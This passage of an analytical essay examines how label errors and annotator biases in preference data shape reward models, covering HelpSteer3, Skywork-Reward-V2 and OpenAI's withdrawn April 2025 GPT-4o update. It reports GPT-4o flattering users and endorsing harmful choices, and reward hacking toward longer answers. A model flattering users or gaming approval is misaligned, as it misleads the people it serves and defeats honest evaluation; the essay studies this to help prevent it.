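On these assumptions, a developer should be willing to pay an annotator with a 5% error rate about five times as much per label as it pays one with a 30% error rate. A label from an annotator with a 5% error rate is worth only about a quarter more than one from an annotator with a 10% error rate. If 30% of Meta's 1.4 million labels were wrong in this random way, about 280,000 labels with a 5% error rate would have carried the same information.

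The calculation also roughly holds when the reward model pools labels on different pairs. Liu and colleagues show that fitting a simple reward model is a logistic regression on the differences between answers. When the answers are close, random errors shrink all the estimated weights by roughly the same factor. Accuracy matters more for test questions, where each label has to be right. A majority vote among 15 independent annotators with 30% error is needed to match one annotator with 5% error.

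The same factor appears in a proof by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, for a version of DPO that corrects for reversed labels. They show that the trained policy falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount of order

(1 / (1 − 2ε)) · √(d/n)

where d is the number of parameters in the policy and n the number of comparisons. To keep this limit constant as ε rises, n has to grow as 1/(1 − 2ε)². The result is a guarantee under simplified assumptions about the policy, so in practice a developer might need fewer labels.

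Error rates in real data seem high enough for the factor to matter. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) cites earlier work in which 19% to 37% of crowd workers' choices were wrong. By the formula, one label at a 19% error rate is worth nearly six at 37%. But these rates depend on which choice is treated as correct. If it is an expert's, every disagreement counts as the crowd worker's error, even when the expert was wrong or both choices were reasonable.

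### Errors that annotators share

The calculation assumes that errors are random. When the error rate is above 50%, 1 − 2ε is negative, and the reward model learns to score the wrong answer higher. For example, if 70% of annotators miss a mistake in a fluent answer, 1 − 2ε is −0.4. As with majority votes, more labels of the same kind make the result worse.

An average error rate can hide this. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 comparisons. In 9,000 of them, annotators make random errors 5% of the time, and in the other 1,000 they miss a mistake in the more fluent answer 70% of the time. The overall error rate is 11.5%. If all those errors were random, the developer could make up for them with about 37% more labels than at a uniform 5%. Instead, the reward model learns to rank fluent mistakes above correct answers. If specialists who missed the mistake only 20% of the time replaced these annotators,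 the overall error rate would fall by just 5 percentage points, to 6.5%, which would make the specialists look like a poor investment. But in the hard comparisons, the signal (the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones) would rise from −0.4 to +0.6.

Shared errors can do harm even when most annotators choose correctly in every pair. Suppose annotators err 10% of the time when the better answer is longer and 40% of the time when it is shorter. If length is unrelated to quality, the longer answer should win half of comparisons, but it will win 65%. The reward model then learns to reward length, which can lead to reward hacking. If annotators instead erred 25% of the time in both cases, the average error rate would be the same, but the longer answer would win half the time.

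Length is one of several biases that Lambert lists in preference data. Annotators also favour certain kinds of formatting, give too much weight to an answer's opening words and prefer answers that flatter them by agreeing. He considers length and formatting biases easier to detect and correct than flattery, which annotation instructions often fail to cover. He also mentions that John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, has asked whether the person who wrote a prompt should judge the answers. Someone who writes a mistaken belief into a prompt may prefer the answer that confirms it. Llama 2's annotators judged answers to their own prompts.

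Specialists may have some of these habits too, since medical training doesn't necessarily remove a preference for tidy formatting. They should help most where annotators share an error because they lack knowledge.

Theoretical work on label errors often excludes the harmful cases. Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the error rate ε is below one half, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) also uses a single error rate below one half. Under that assumption, a developer who collects enough labels can always identify the better answer.

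### Experiments with noisy labels

Gao and colleagues, at Google, tested the effect of labelling errors by adding them deliberately. They used an 11-billion-parameter reward model to define which answer was better, then corrupted between 5% and 50% of these labels. They trained a 770-million-parameter model on the resulting labels with DPO, for summarisation and dialogue, and used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's answers beat those of the starting model.

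Raising the error rate by 10 percentage points lowered the win rate by less than 10 points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. This fits the formula reasonably well, since going from 0% to 10% error leaves 64% of the information in the labels, while going from 30% to 40% leaves only a quarter of what remained at 30%. At 45% error, training still produced a model that won more than half the time. At 50%, where the labels are meaningless, the win rate dropped below half, so training left the model worse than no training. A stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model generally did not help.

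The researchers introduced errors in three ways: they reversed labels at random, made mistakes more likely when two answers were close, and added random noise to each answer's score. All three did similar harm at the same error rate, so they concluded that the rate matters and the type does not. But all three were kinds of random error, and none favoured a recognisable feature such as length or fluency. The result therefore doesn't show whether errors that annotators share, such as favouring longer answers, do more harm.

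*Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) reports that reversing 40% of the labels lowered preference accuracy, the share of comparisons that a trained model ranks correctly, from 63.63% to 55.23%. A training method designed to tolerate wrong labels started higher, at 66.22%, but still fell to 58.83%, so it recovered less than half of the lost accuracy. It was more accurate even before any labels were reversed, which suggests that the original data already contained errors.

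Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the amount of data and the label noise separately. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator and trained smaller reward models on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They then used each small model to pick the best of many answers and checked the picks against the large model. In a second series of experiments, they drew the labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

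In both series, the best achievable improvement grew very slowly, roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. In the formula without the constants that Aouad and colleagues fitted to their data, cutting M from 300,000 to 60,000 lowers the improvement by only about 7%. The fit was slightly looser with noisy labels, and they suspect that more data is needed before the noise averages out. That agrees with the derivation, but they did not measure how many noisy labels replace one clean one. They suggest testing with human preferences as a next step.

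Their result affects how much the factor of five matters to a developer. If random errors only reduce the effective number of labels, going from 5% to 30% error is like losing four-fifths of the dataset. With 300,000 comparisons, that loss would hardly affect the final model, so there would be little reason to pay for more accurate annotators. Accuracy saves money only if the developer would otherwise buy extra labels to make up for the errors. But when annotators share an error, the loss does not shrink as the dataset grows, so the case for specialists is much stronger.

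*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used a much larger dataset and found that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a small initial set barely improved a reward model, while adding checked ones kept improving it. If the unchecked labels had only random errors, at a rate below 50%, 12 million of them should have helped noticeably. Either they contained shared errors, or they mostly repeated what the model had already learned from the initial set.

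Whether extra labels help may also depend on how varied the prompts are, which the formula doesn't account for. Aouad and colleagues always used 300 comparisons per prompt, so their smallest dataset covered 2 prompts and their largest 1,000. Some of the improvement they attribute to more comparisons may come from more varied prompts. Prompt quality may matter too. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) found that better-written prompts tended to have higher-scoring answers, but this is only a correlation, and the scores came from a reward model.

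Touvron and colleagues asked for one comparison per prompt, whereas OpenAI had asked for a ranking of many answers, because they wanted to cover a wider range of prompts. On the same budget, a developer who buys comparisons this way and pays five times as much for each will cover only a fifth as many prompts. So even if the formula is exactly right about the information in each label, an expert is worth hiring for ordinary prompts only at somewhat less than five times the usual rate. For prompts where most other annotators would choose the wrong answer, the formula sets no upper limit on the price, because no number of cheaper labels gives the same result.

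## Specialist annotators in NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 dataset

OpenAI and Anthropic trained their 2022 assistants without specialists, so those projects can't show whether specialists make fewer of the errors that other annotators share. The chipmaker NVIDIA later paid for specialist judgements and published them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 preference comparisons, 54% of them made by people who had to meet a special requirement, such as having a degree. The dataset is probably the best documented open preference dataset of its kind.

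### The annotators and their task

Over 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions worked on the dataset. Scale AI recruited annotators for the general, coding and STEM prompts, and the translation company Translated recruited them for the multilingual ones. The prompts came from WildChat and ShareGPT, two collections of real conversations with chatbots.

| Subset | Comparisons | Special entry requirement | Source of prompts |
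|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | None | WildChat |
| STEM | 4,918 | Degree in a relevant subject | WildChat |
| Code | 8,857 | Work experience in software engineering | ShareGPT |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | Fluency in the language | ShareGPT |

These requirements are modest. A physics graduate may be no better than a careful generalist at judging an answer about protein folding, so the value of the annotators' expertise depends heavily on how closely Scale AI matched people to prompts, which Wang and colleagues don't describe. The final dataset also contains only about 20 to 30 judgements per person on average, which is hardly enough to find out how reliable someone is. OpenAI, by contrast, could correct its 40 contractors in a shared chat room.

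Each annotator saw a prompt with answers from two of 17 models. They rated each answer from 1 to 5 on qualities such as correctness and clarity, then compared the two on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale has no zero, so annotators had to prefer one answer unless they marked both as invalid. They also explained their preference in 10 to 50 words.

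NVIDIA had used much the same design before and published the results in two stages. *HelpSteer2* (2024) included only the ratings. Annotators gave the top mark for correctness to answers that contained nothing false and left out no necessary detail. *Steerable Pluralism* (2025) gives the dataset's size as 10,679 prompts with two answers each. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) then released the comparisons that annotators had made alongside those ratings in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The comparisons showed differences that the ratings had missed, since annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of cases where both had the same helpfulness rating.

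HelpSteer3's annotators could search the web to check facts, but NVIDIA prohibited them from using language models. Without such a ban, a dataset presented as human judgement may partly consist of model output. Both vendors took measures to enforce the ban, though outsiders cannot easily check how well these worked.

The instructions put overall helpfulness first, then correctness, then clarity. If two answers seemed tied, annotators were to slightly prefer the shorter one. Software engineers also had to consider whether code had enough comments and followed established style. All annotators had to skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, so the dataset has no doctors judging medical advice or lawyers judging legal advice.

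### What the cleaning rule removes

Three to five people judged each pair independently, and NVIDIA combined their scores into one label. The team removed a pair if any annotator had marked both answers as invalid. It then kept the three scores closest to one another and dropped the pair if those three were more than 2 points apart. Otherwise, it averaged the three scores and rounded to the nearest whole number. Pairs with a final score of 0 are in the published dataset, but the team didn't train on them.

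Suppose five annotators give −2, −2, −1, +2 and +3. The three closest scores are −2, −2 and −1. Their average is −1.67, which rounds to a label of −2, meaning the first answer is better. This label leaves out the two annotators who clearly preferred the second answer, one of them as strongly as the scale allows. If NVIDIA had averaged all five scores, the result would have been 0, and it would have treated the pair as a tie and left it out of training.

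Adding annotators can make this worse. If three people score a pair +1, +1 and −3, their scores are 4 points apart and the pair is dropped. If two more people each give +1, the rule can discard the −3, and the pair enters training with the label +1. That label is wrong if the person who gave −3 was the only one to notice a serious mistake.

Wang and colleagues report a quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 for HelpSteer3 and call this strong agreement. Quadratic weighting counts a disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1. But they calculated kappa after cleaning the data, and the cleaning produces a high kappa almost regardless of how annotators behave.

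To see this, suppose three annotators never read the answers and each pick one of the six scores at random. Of the 216 equally likely combinations, 60 are within the 2-point limit, and in 54 of those 60 all three scores favour the same answer. Among the 60, the average squared difference between two annotators' scores is 1.47. If the same scores were paired by chance, it would be 8.60. The weighted kappa is therefore

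κ = 1 − 1.47 / 8.60 = 0.83

Pure guessing would score almost as high as HelpSteer3's annotators did. (If the calculation treats −1 and +1 as neighbouring options, guessing gives 0.76.)

The annotators were surely not guessing, judging by how few pairs such a rule removes. Three people guessing would lose 72% of their pairs at the 2-point limit, while HelpSteer2-Preference lost only 10% under nearly the same rule. Its kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843 after cleaning, and to 0.878 once the team had also dropped the 22% of samples that averaged to zero. Wang and colleagues report kappa for HelpSteer3 only after cleaning, so it doesn't show how often the specialists originally agreed. The STEM graduates' kappa of 0.894 is nearly the same as the general annotators' 0.896, but the cleaning would hide most of any difference.

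Whether to discard disagreements between annotators depends on their cause. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) re-examined HelpSteer2's individual ratings, including those NVIDIA had filtered out. Annotators clearly disagreed on 24% of pairs. In a sample of these pairs, the disagreement often had several causes. Length played a part in 44% of them, formatting in 32%, errors in the answers in 24%, and ambiguous prompts in 22%.

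The cleaning rule uses only the scores, so it treats a disagreement about length the same as one where a single annotator has spotted an error. Dropping the pair or following the majority does little harm to a model's accuracy in the first case, but discarding the score of the annotator who spotted an error loses the expert judgment NVIDIA hired specialists to provide. A reviewer could have read the written reason behind each strong dissent before discarding it, which might have distinguished the two cases.

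### Reward models trained on each subset

Wang and colleagues trained reward models from Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta. They used a version of the Bradley–Terry loss that keeps some of the strength of each preference:

L = −m · log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

m is the size of the label (1, 2 or 3), so a "much better" pair has three times the weight of a "slightly better" one. In Wang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, this loss scored 92.7% on an older benchmark, compared with 91.5% for both the ordinary loss and Llama 2's margin. The annotators' written reasons were less useful. A model trained to write a reason before choosing scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for one trained only to choose.

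For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used two newer benchmarks. RM-Bench has about 1,330 prompts. According to *AdaJudge* (2026), each comes with a good and a bad answer in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the "hard" comparisons, the bad answer has the more elaborate style, so a reward model that favours length or formatting will get them wrong. JudgeBench tests whether a model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one in general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

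| Training data | Comparisons in dataset | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and Code | 32,413 | 79.9% | 71.1% | 73.7% |
| Multilingual only | 8,063 | 82.4% | 80.0% | 69.4% |
| All four subsets | 40,476 | 78.5% | 71.9% | 68.9% |
| General only | 18,638 | 77.1% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| STEM only | 4,918 | 78.4% | 70.1% | 68.9% |
| Code only | 8,857 | 73.5% | 52.2% | 72.0% |
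| HelpSteer2-Preference | 9,125 | 77.3% | 64.5% | 68.6% |

The headline results, 82.4% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench, come from two different models, each trained on part of the data. They are roughly 10 points above the best scores in the papers that introduced those benchmarks (70.1% and 64.3%). The model trained on all the data was hardly better than one trained from the same starting point on HelpSteer2-Preference, which is less than a quarter the size.

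A stronger base model also explains part of the gain. NVIDIA's previous reward model, a version of Llama 3.1 trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, scored 70.7% on RM-Bench. Training Llama 3.3 on the same comparisons, with a somewhat different recipe, raised the score to 77.3%. So more than half of the 11.7-point improvement over the previous model required no new annotations. On JudgeBench, however, the new data accounted for about 5 of the 7 points gained.

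The closest thing to a test of expertise is comparing the STEM and General subsets, which had the same vendor and took their prompts from the same collection. The STEM subset did about as well with roughly a quarter as many comparisons. Each STEM graduate's judgement may have been as useful as several ordinary ones. But Aouad and colleagues found that reward models improve very slowly as data is added, so a quarter of the General data might have done just as well. STEM prompts may also resemble the benchmark questions more closely than General prompts do.

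The model trained on the Code subset did surprisingly badly on code, answering 54.8% of JudgeBench's coding questions correctly, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on STEM graduates' comparisons. Scores in this category move in steps of about 2.4 points, which implies only around 42 questions, so the difference is 23 correct against 28. Still, the result is consistent with how NVIDIA instructed its engineers. It asked them to value comments and coding style, while both benchmarks measure only whether the code is correct. A developer can check correctness far more cheaply with unit tests. Engineers are more useful for judging whether colleagues could read and maintain the code.

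The best RM-Bench score has little to do with technical knowledge either. It came from the model trained on the multilingual subset, whose annotators had to be fluent in languages such as Chinese, Korean and French. That model was much less biased toward long answers. It chose the correct answer 84.7% of the time when both answers were concise and 78.3% of the time when the wrong answer was longer. For the model trained on the English subsets, accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%.

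In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the specialists and the general annotators judged different pairs of responses, so the results don't separate the effect of expertise from the effects of the amount of data, the newer prompts or the instructions.

### Training a policy

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models to train Llama 3.3. They used RLOO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and rewards each one for scoring above the average of the others. They tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult user prompts, with another language model judging the answers. Training with the reward model based on the English subsets raised the score from 62.4 to 87.0, while the multilingual reward model raised it to only 69.8. NVIDIA's previous reward model raised it to 80.7, despite scoring almost 12 points below the multilingual one on RM-Bench.

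This comparison is not entirely fair, because each policy trained on the prompts that went with its reward model, and the best policy trained for 430 steps while the multilingual one trained for 90. Answer length may also have affected the result, since the reward model trained on the English subsets favours longer answers, as do many models used as judges.

One published example shows how that can hide errors. When asked for a folk tune in ABC notation, a way of writing music as text, the policy trained with the English subsets added a long guide to the notation. The guide says that an apostrophe raises a note by a semitone, when it raises it by an octave, and that square brackets enclose the melody, when they enclose chords. A folk musician would notice these errors at once, but a STEM degree wouldn't help an annotator find them. One example can't show how common such errors are.

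### Skywork-Reward-V2's checked public data

While NVIDIA bought new judgements from thousands of people, the developer Skywork AI collected 40 million existing comparisons from public datasets and tried to find out which labels to trust. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of comparisons, and language models then labelled similar ones using the human-checked examples as a guide. The team trained a reward model on the result, tested it against the human labels, and looked for new comparisons similar to those it got wrong. After eight rounds, the team had about a million comparisons.

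The second stage needed no more human work. The team kept public labels that agreed with its reward models and used language models to decide many of the others. This produced 26 million comparisons for training. Human judgement still strongly influenced them, because people had checked the examples that guided the automatic labelling. Some of that judgement came from NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, which was among the sources of the dataset Skywork started from.

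Skywork also tested what its human annotators contributed. Adding comparisons that language models had filtered without human guidance raised the reward model's average score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a second test, the same people worked under three conditions:

| What annotators had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new annotations (starting model) | 71.0 | |
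| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 | +0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and specific guidelines | 72.1 | +1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a full checking procedure | 74.2 | +3.2 |

When annotators used tools, they had to look up factual claims and have a language model run code, but they made the final decision themselves. They labelled a different set of comparisons without tools, and the team found that the choice of comparisons alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points. So the unaided judgements may not have helped at all, while the judgements made with tools clearly did.

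NVIDIA banned its annotators from using language models, while Skywork allowed them. Skywork's experiment can't show whether the ban was a mistake, because Skywork introduced search, language models and the checking procedure together, and NVIDIA's annotators could already search. But the experiment shows that working conditions can greatly change how useful the same person's judgement is. A specialist who judges from memory may well be less useful than a generalist who looks things up, though neither project compared the two.

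NVIDIA discarded suspect labels, whereas Skywork reversed labels from its discarded pool and added them to the training data of an experimental model. That model scored 96.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 92.8% without the reversed labels. Reversing a label is reasonable if it was wrong, but would be much riskier if two qualified people had disagreed about it.

### The best scores in 2026

The newest results come from *Skill-RM* (2026), which gives a general language model a package of instructions and resources for judging answers. Like Skywork, it reports results on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the best of several answers. The table compares these systems with NVIDIA's, including a "generative" reward model that writes a critique before giving a score and averages 32 attempts.

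| Reward model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, General, STEM and Code | 79.9% | 73.7% | not reported |
| HelpSteer3, Multilingual | 82.4% | 69.4% | not reported |
| HelpSteer3, all subsets, generative | 84.0% | 78.6% | not reported |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 8B, from Qwen3 | 82.6% | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, 8B, from Llama 3.1 | 92.8% | 80.0% | 84.1% |
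| *Skywork-Reward-V2*, experimental version | 96.0% | 83.4% | 86.5% |
| *Skill-RM*, 27B | 91.5% | 82.1% | 85.0% |
| *Skill-RM*, 122B | 84.2% | 85.2% | 82.9% |

Of the models compared here, Skywork's experimental model has the highest scores on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. On JudgeBench, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 86.2% in Skywork's tests, slightly higher than any of them. These figures date from mid-2025 and June 2026, and frontier models released since then may be better judges.

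Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model easily beat NVIDIA's conventional 70-billion-parameter ones, so a very large set of public comparisons with some human checking can outperform a much smaller set made partly by specialists. But the base model also matters a great deal. Skywork's Qwen3 version, trained on the same data and the same size as its Llama 3.1 version, scored 10 points lower on RM-Bench, about the same as NVIDIA's best conventional model.

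It is also unclear how well these scores predict training results. The original RewardBench had become nearly useless by 2025. Top models exceeded 95%, and Skywork found that raising a model's score from about 80% to over 90% did not reliably improve its results on other benchmarks. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (2026) cites research that questions whether accuracy on such fixed tests predicts how well the trained policy will behave. NVIDIA's multilingual reward model may be an example, since it scored high on RM-Bench but produced a comparatively weak policy.

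Many professions have had little data for testing reward models. According to *LegalRewardBench* (2026), an earlier legal benchmark took its labels only from language models, and no legal benchmark for reward models yet had human-verified labels. NVIDIA's annotators skipped legal and medical advice, so HelpSteer3 provides no evidence about what lawyers or doctors would add in their own fields.

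## GPT-4o's April 2025 update and faults that raters miss

NVIDIA's annotators had written instructions, permission to look up facts and at least two other people judging the same pair. A ChatGPT user who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer has none of these. But such ratings cost OpenAI almost nothing, and by April 2025 about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. That month, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained partly on these ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them when it should have corrected them.

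### The update and the rollback

OpenAI published two accounts of what happened. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared on 29 April, the company blamed itself for having "focused too much on short-term feedback". Most of the detail comes from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which followed three days later.

GPT-4o's reinforcement learning combined rewards for whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether users liked it, and whether it followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory (what ChatGPT retains about a user) and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

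The new model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests of behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. But one measure in OpenAI's A/B tests is the share of thumbs-up ratings, and the company had just trained the model to earn them. The A/B test was therefore poorly suited to revealing a fault in the ratings themselves.

The other check was hands-on testing by OpenAI's own experts, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well. Some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, and OpenAI had no test for it in its launch process. The company chose the favourable results with users over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

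OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. In one widely shared exchange, it congratulated a user who said they had stopped taking prescribed psychiatric medication. By Sunday the problem was clear to the company. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

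The testers were experts in how the model should behave, and they noticed something that didn't show up in a much larger number of ratings. This is some evidence that expert judgement is valuable, but OpenAI hasn't said how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. If testers doubted most updates, ignoring their doubts in April would have been more reasonable than it now looks.

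OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. Most of these changes affect the decision to launch. OpenAI said it would also give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight in training, but it did not commit in either account to removing the ratings from the reward.

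### What OpenAI knew about the cause

OpenAI could be fairly sure that the update as a whole caused the sycophancy, since the previous version had behaved better, but it was much less sure which change was responsible. Its "early assessment" was that each change may have contributed when combined with the others. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

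OpenAI did not report retraining the update with one change left out at a time, which could have helped identify the cause of GPT-4o's sycophancy. The common explanation, that thumbs-up ratings caused it, is plausible but is a stronger claim than OpenAI made.

Later research suggests that memory may also make models more likely to agree with users when they shouldn't. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a message from an invented user, with or without a one-paragraph profile of that user before it. The profile raised the rate at which models wrongly agreed with the user by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini, a smaller relative of the model OpenAI withdrew. A profile of someone else made little difference. Real memories are often sparser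 and messier than these profiles, so the effect in ordinary use may be smaller.

### How approval becomes a reward

A thumbs-up records whether the user approved of an answer when they read it. Someone who asks whether to leave their job can't yet know whether the advice was good, but they can tell at once whether it supports what they already wanted to do. If most users like being agreed with, their ratings share the same error, so collecting more won't average it out, and a model trained on them learns to treat agreement as a sign of quality.

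Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how reinforcement learning magnifies such a preference. For prompts in which the user reveals a false belief, they compare the answers that endorse it with those that don't. In the notation used earlier for the penalised objective, training increases agreement with a false belief exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for the agreeing answers than for the others. In the simplest case, the rewards differ only by a fixed bonus b for agreement, and training multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by exp(b/β).

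Suppose the starting model agrees with mistaken users 20% of the time, and annotators choose an agreeing answer over an otherwise equally appealing correction 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference gives agreement a reward bonus of log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. With β = 0.1, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the trained model agrees with mistaken users 65% of the time. With β = 0.05, it agrees 93% of the time. The effect would be smaller in practice because real training usually stops short of the best possible policy, but a preference that is barely visible in the comparisons can still dominate the model's behaviour.

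The result also depends on the starting model. If that model agreed with mistaken users only 0.1% of the time, the same bonus at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to just 0.7%. Because the formula uses exponentials, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can make the model more sycophantic even if corrections score better on average. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favoured agreement, and that such gaps changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

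The same arithmetic shows how OpenAI's suspicion could be right. Suppose, using invented numbers, that its main reward scored agreement with a mistaken user 0.2 below a correction, while the user ratings scored it 0.3 above. If the ratings made up 30% of the total reward, the total would still favor corrections by 0.05, and training at β = 0.1 would reduce agreement from 20% to 13%. If they made up 50%, the total would favor agreement by 0.05, and the same training would raise agreement from 20% to 29%. A moderate change in the weights could therefore turn a reward that discourages sycophancy into one that encourages it.

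Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with the user, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing. In the example with the 55% preference, the penalty would be 0.2. But the developer would still need to know which users were mistaken, and in medicine or law that may take an expert.

### Evidence from human comparisons

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether crowd workers preferred answers that agreed with the user, using 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons Anthropic had collected from its workers. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether an answer matched the user's beliefs, and then estimated how much each feature affected the workers' choices. No feature changed an answer's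 probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs consistently had one of the largest effects, though the workers also favoured truthful answers.

A second experiment used 266 common misconceptions. For each one, five crowd workers without internet access chose between an answer that convincingly supported the misconception and one that corrected it and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. Their mistakes more likely came from not knowing the right answer than from a wish to be flattered, because they hadn't stated these beliefs themselves.

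This setup imitates sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that is better than they are at a task, and researchers use experts or answers already known to be correct to measure how well the supervision worked. Researchers can then study the supervision of models that outperform their supervisors while someone can still check the results.

The reward model used to train Claude 2 had learned partly from crowd workers' choices, and it made similar mistakes. It scored the sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored the correction higher, but on the hardest misconceptions it still favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Sharma and colleagues then prompted a model to be sycophantic, had it write 4,096 answers to each misconception, and used the reward model to pick the best. On the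 hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A judge that always preferred the truth would have reduced that to about 25%. The difference shows roughly how much better judgement could achieve without changing the model that writes the answers.

Optimizing against this reward model didn't always increase sycophancy, however. Some forms became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, but using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model made some forms less common. Sycophancy was also present before reinforcement learning began, so pre-training and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

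In the most recent check, Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta recorded both how far each answer agreed with the user's claim and whether that claim was valid, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic. They examined Anthropic's comparisons, votes by users of the public website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which they preferred the one that agreed less.

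| User's claim | Anthropic crowd workers | Chatbot Arena users | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claim | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claim | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claim | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In many comparisons, the two answers were equally agreeable. When they differed, people preferred the more agreeable one 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% of the time in the third. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple account that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They also cite earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy (such as unwarranted emotional or moral support) in preferred answers than in rejected ones across four datasets.

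Even with small margins, the preference could do harm, because training can greatly magnify it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied the labels without training a model on them, but they note that rewarding agreement with users who are right could still teach a model to agree more generally. Their grader was a language model, though it matched human judgements about 92% of the time.

The Chatbot Arena figures are probably the most relevant to GPT-4o, because Arena users, like people who click thumbs-up in ChatGPT, judge answers to their own messages. They preferred agreement most strongly on moral and interpersonal claims that were wrong, where it did the most harm. Their preference also grew with the stakes, from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, whereas among Anthropic's crowd workers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9. The datasets also differ in their prompts and models,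 so judging one's own conversation may not be the whole explanation, but the contrast is a reason to be careful with user ratings in particular.

Ordinary quality checks may miss the problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can bias all annotators in the same way, which agreement checks won't reveal. The problem may also grow as models train. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that people short of time made more errors judging a model's answers after training had rewarded the model for winning their approval.

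Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily help. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. One rubric rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They trained a small Llama model separately on each of 20 such rubrics. The resulting models wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time on average, compared with 36.9% after training on rubrics with the opposite emphasis. They chose the values because they were likely to produce this effect, so it may be weaker in practice.

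### CriticGPT

Instead of hiring annotators who know more, a developer can help its existing annotators notice more faults. OpenAI tried this in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4 and trained to read a question and an answer and list problems with the answer. The answers were mostly Python code written by ChatGPT. In earlier sandwiching experiments, people working with a model answered exam and reading questions more accurately than either did alone, but reviewing code is closer to what annotators actually do.

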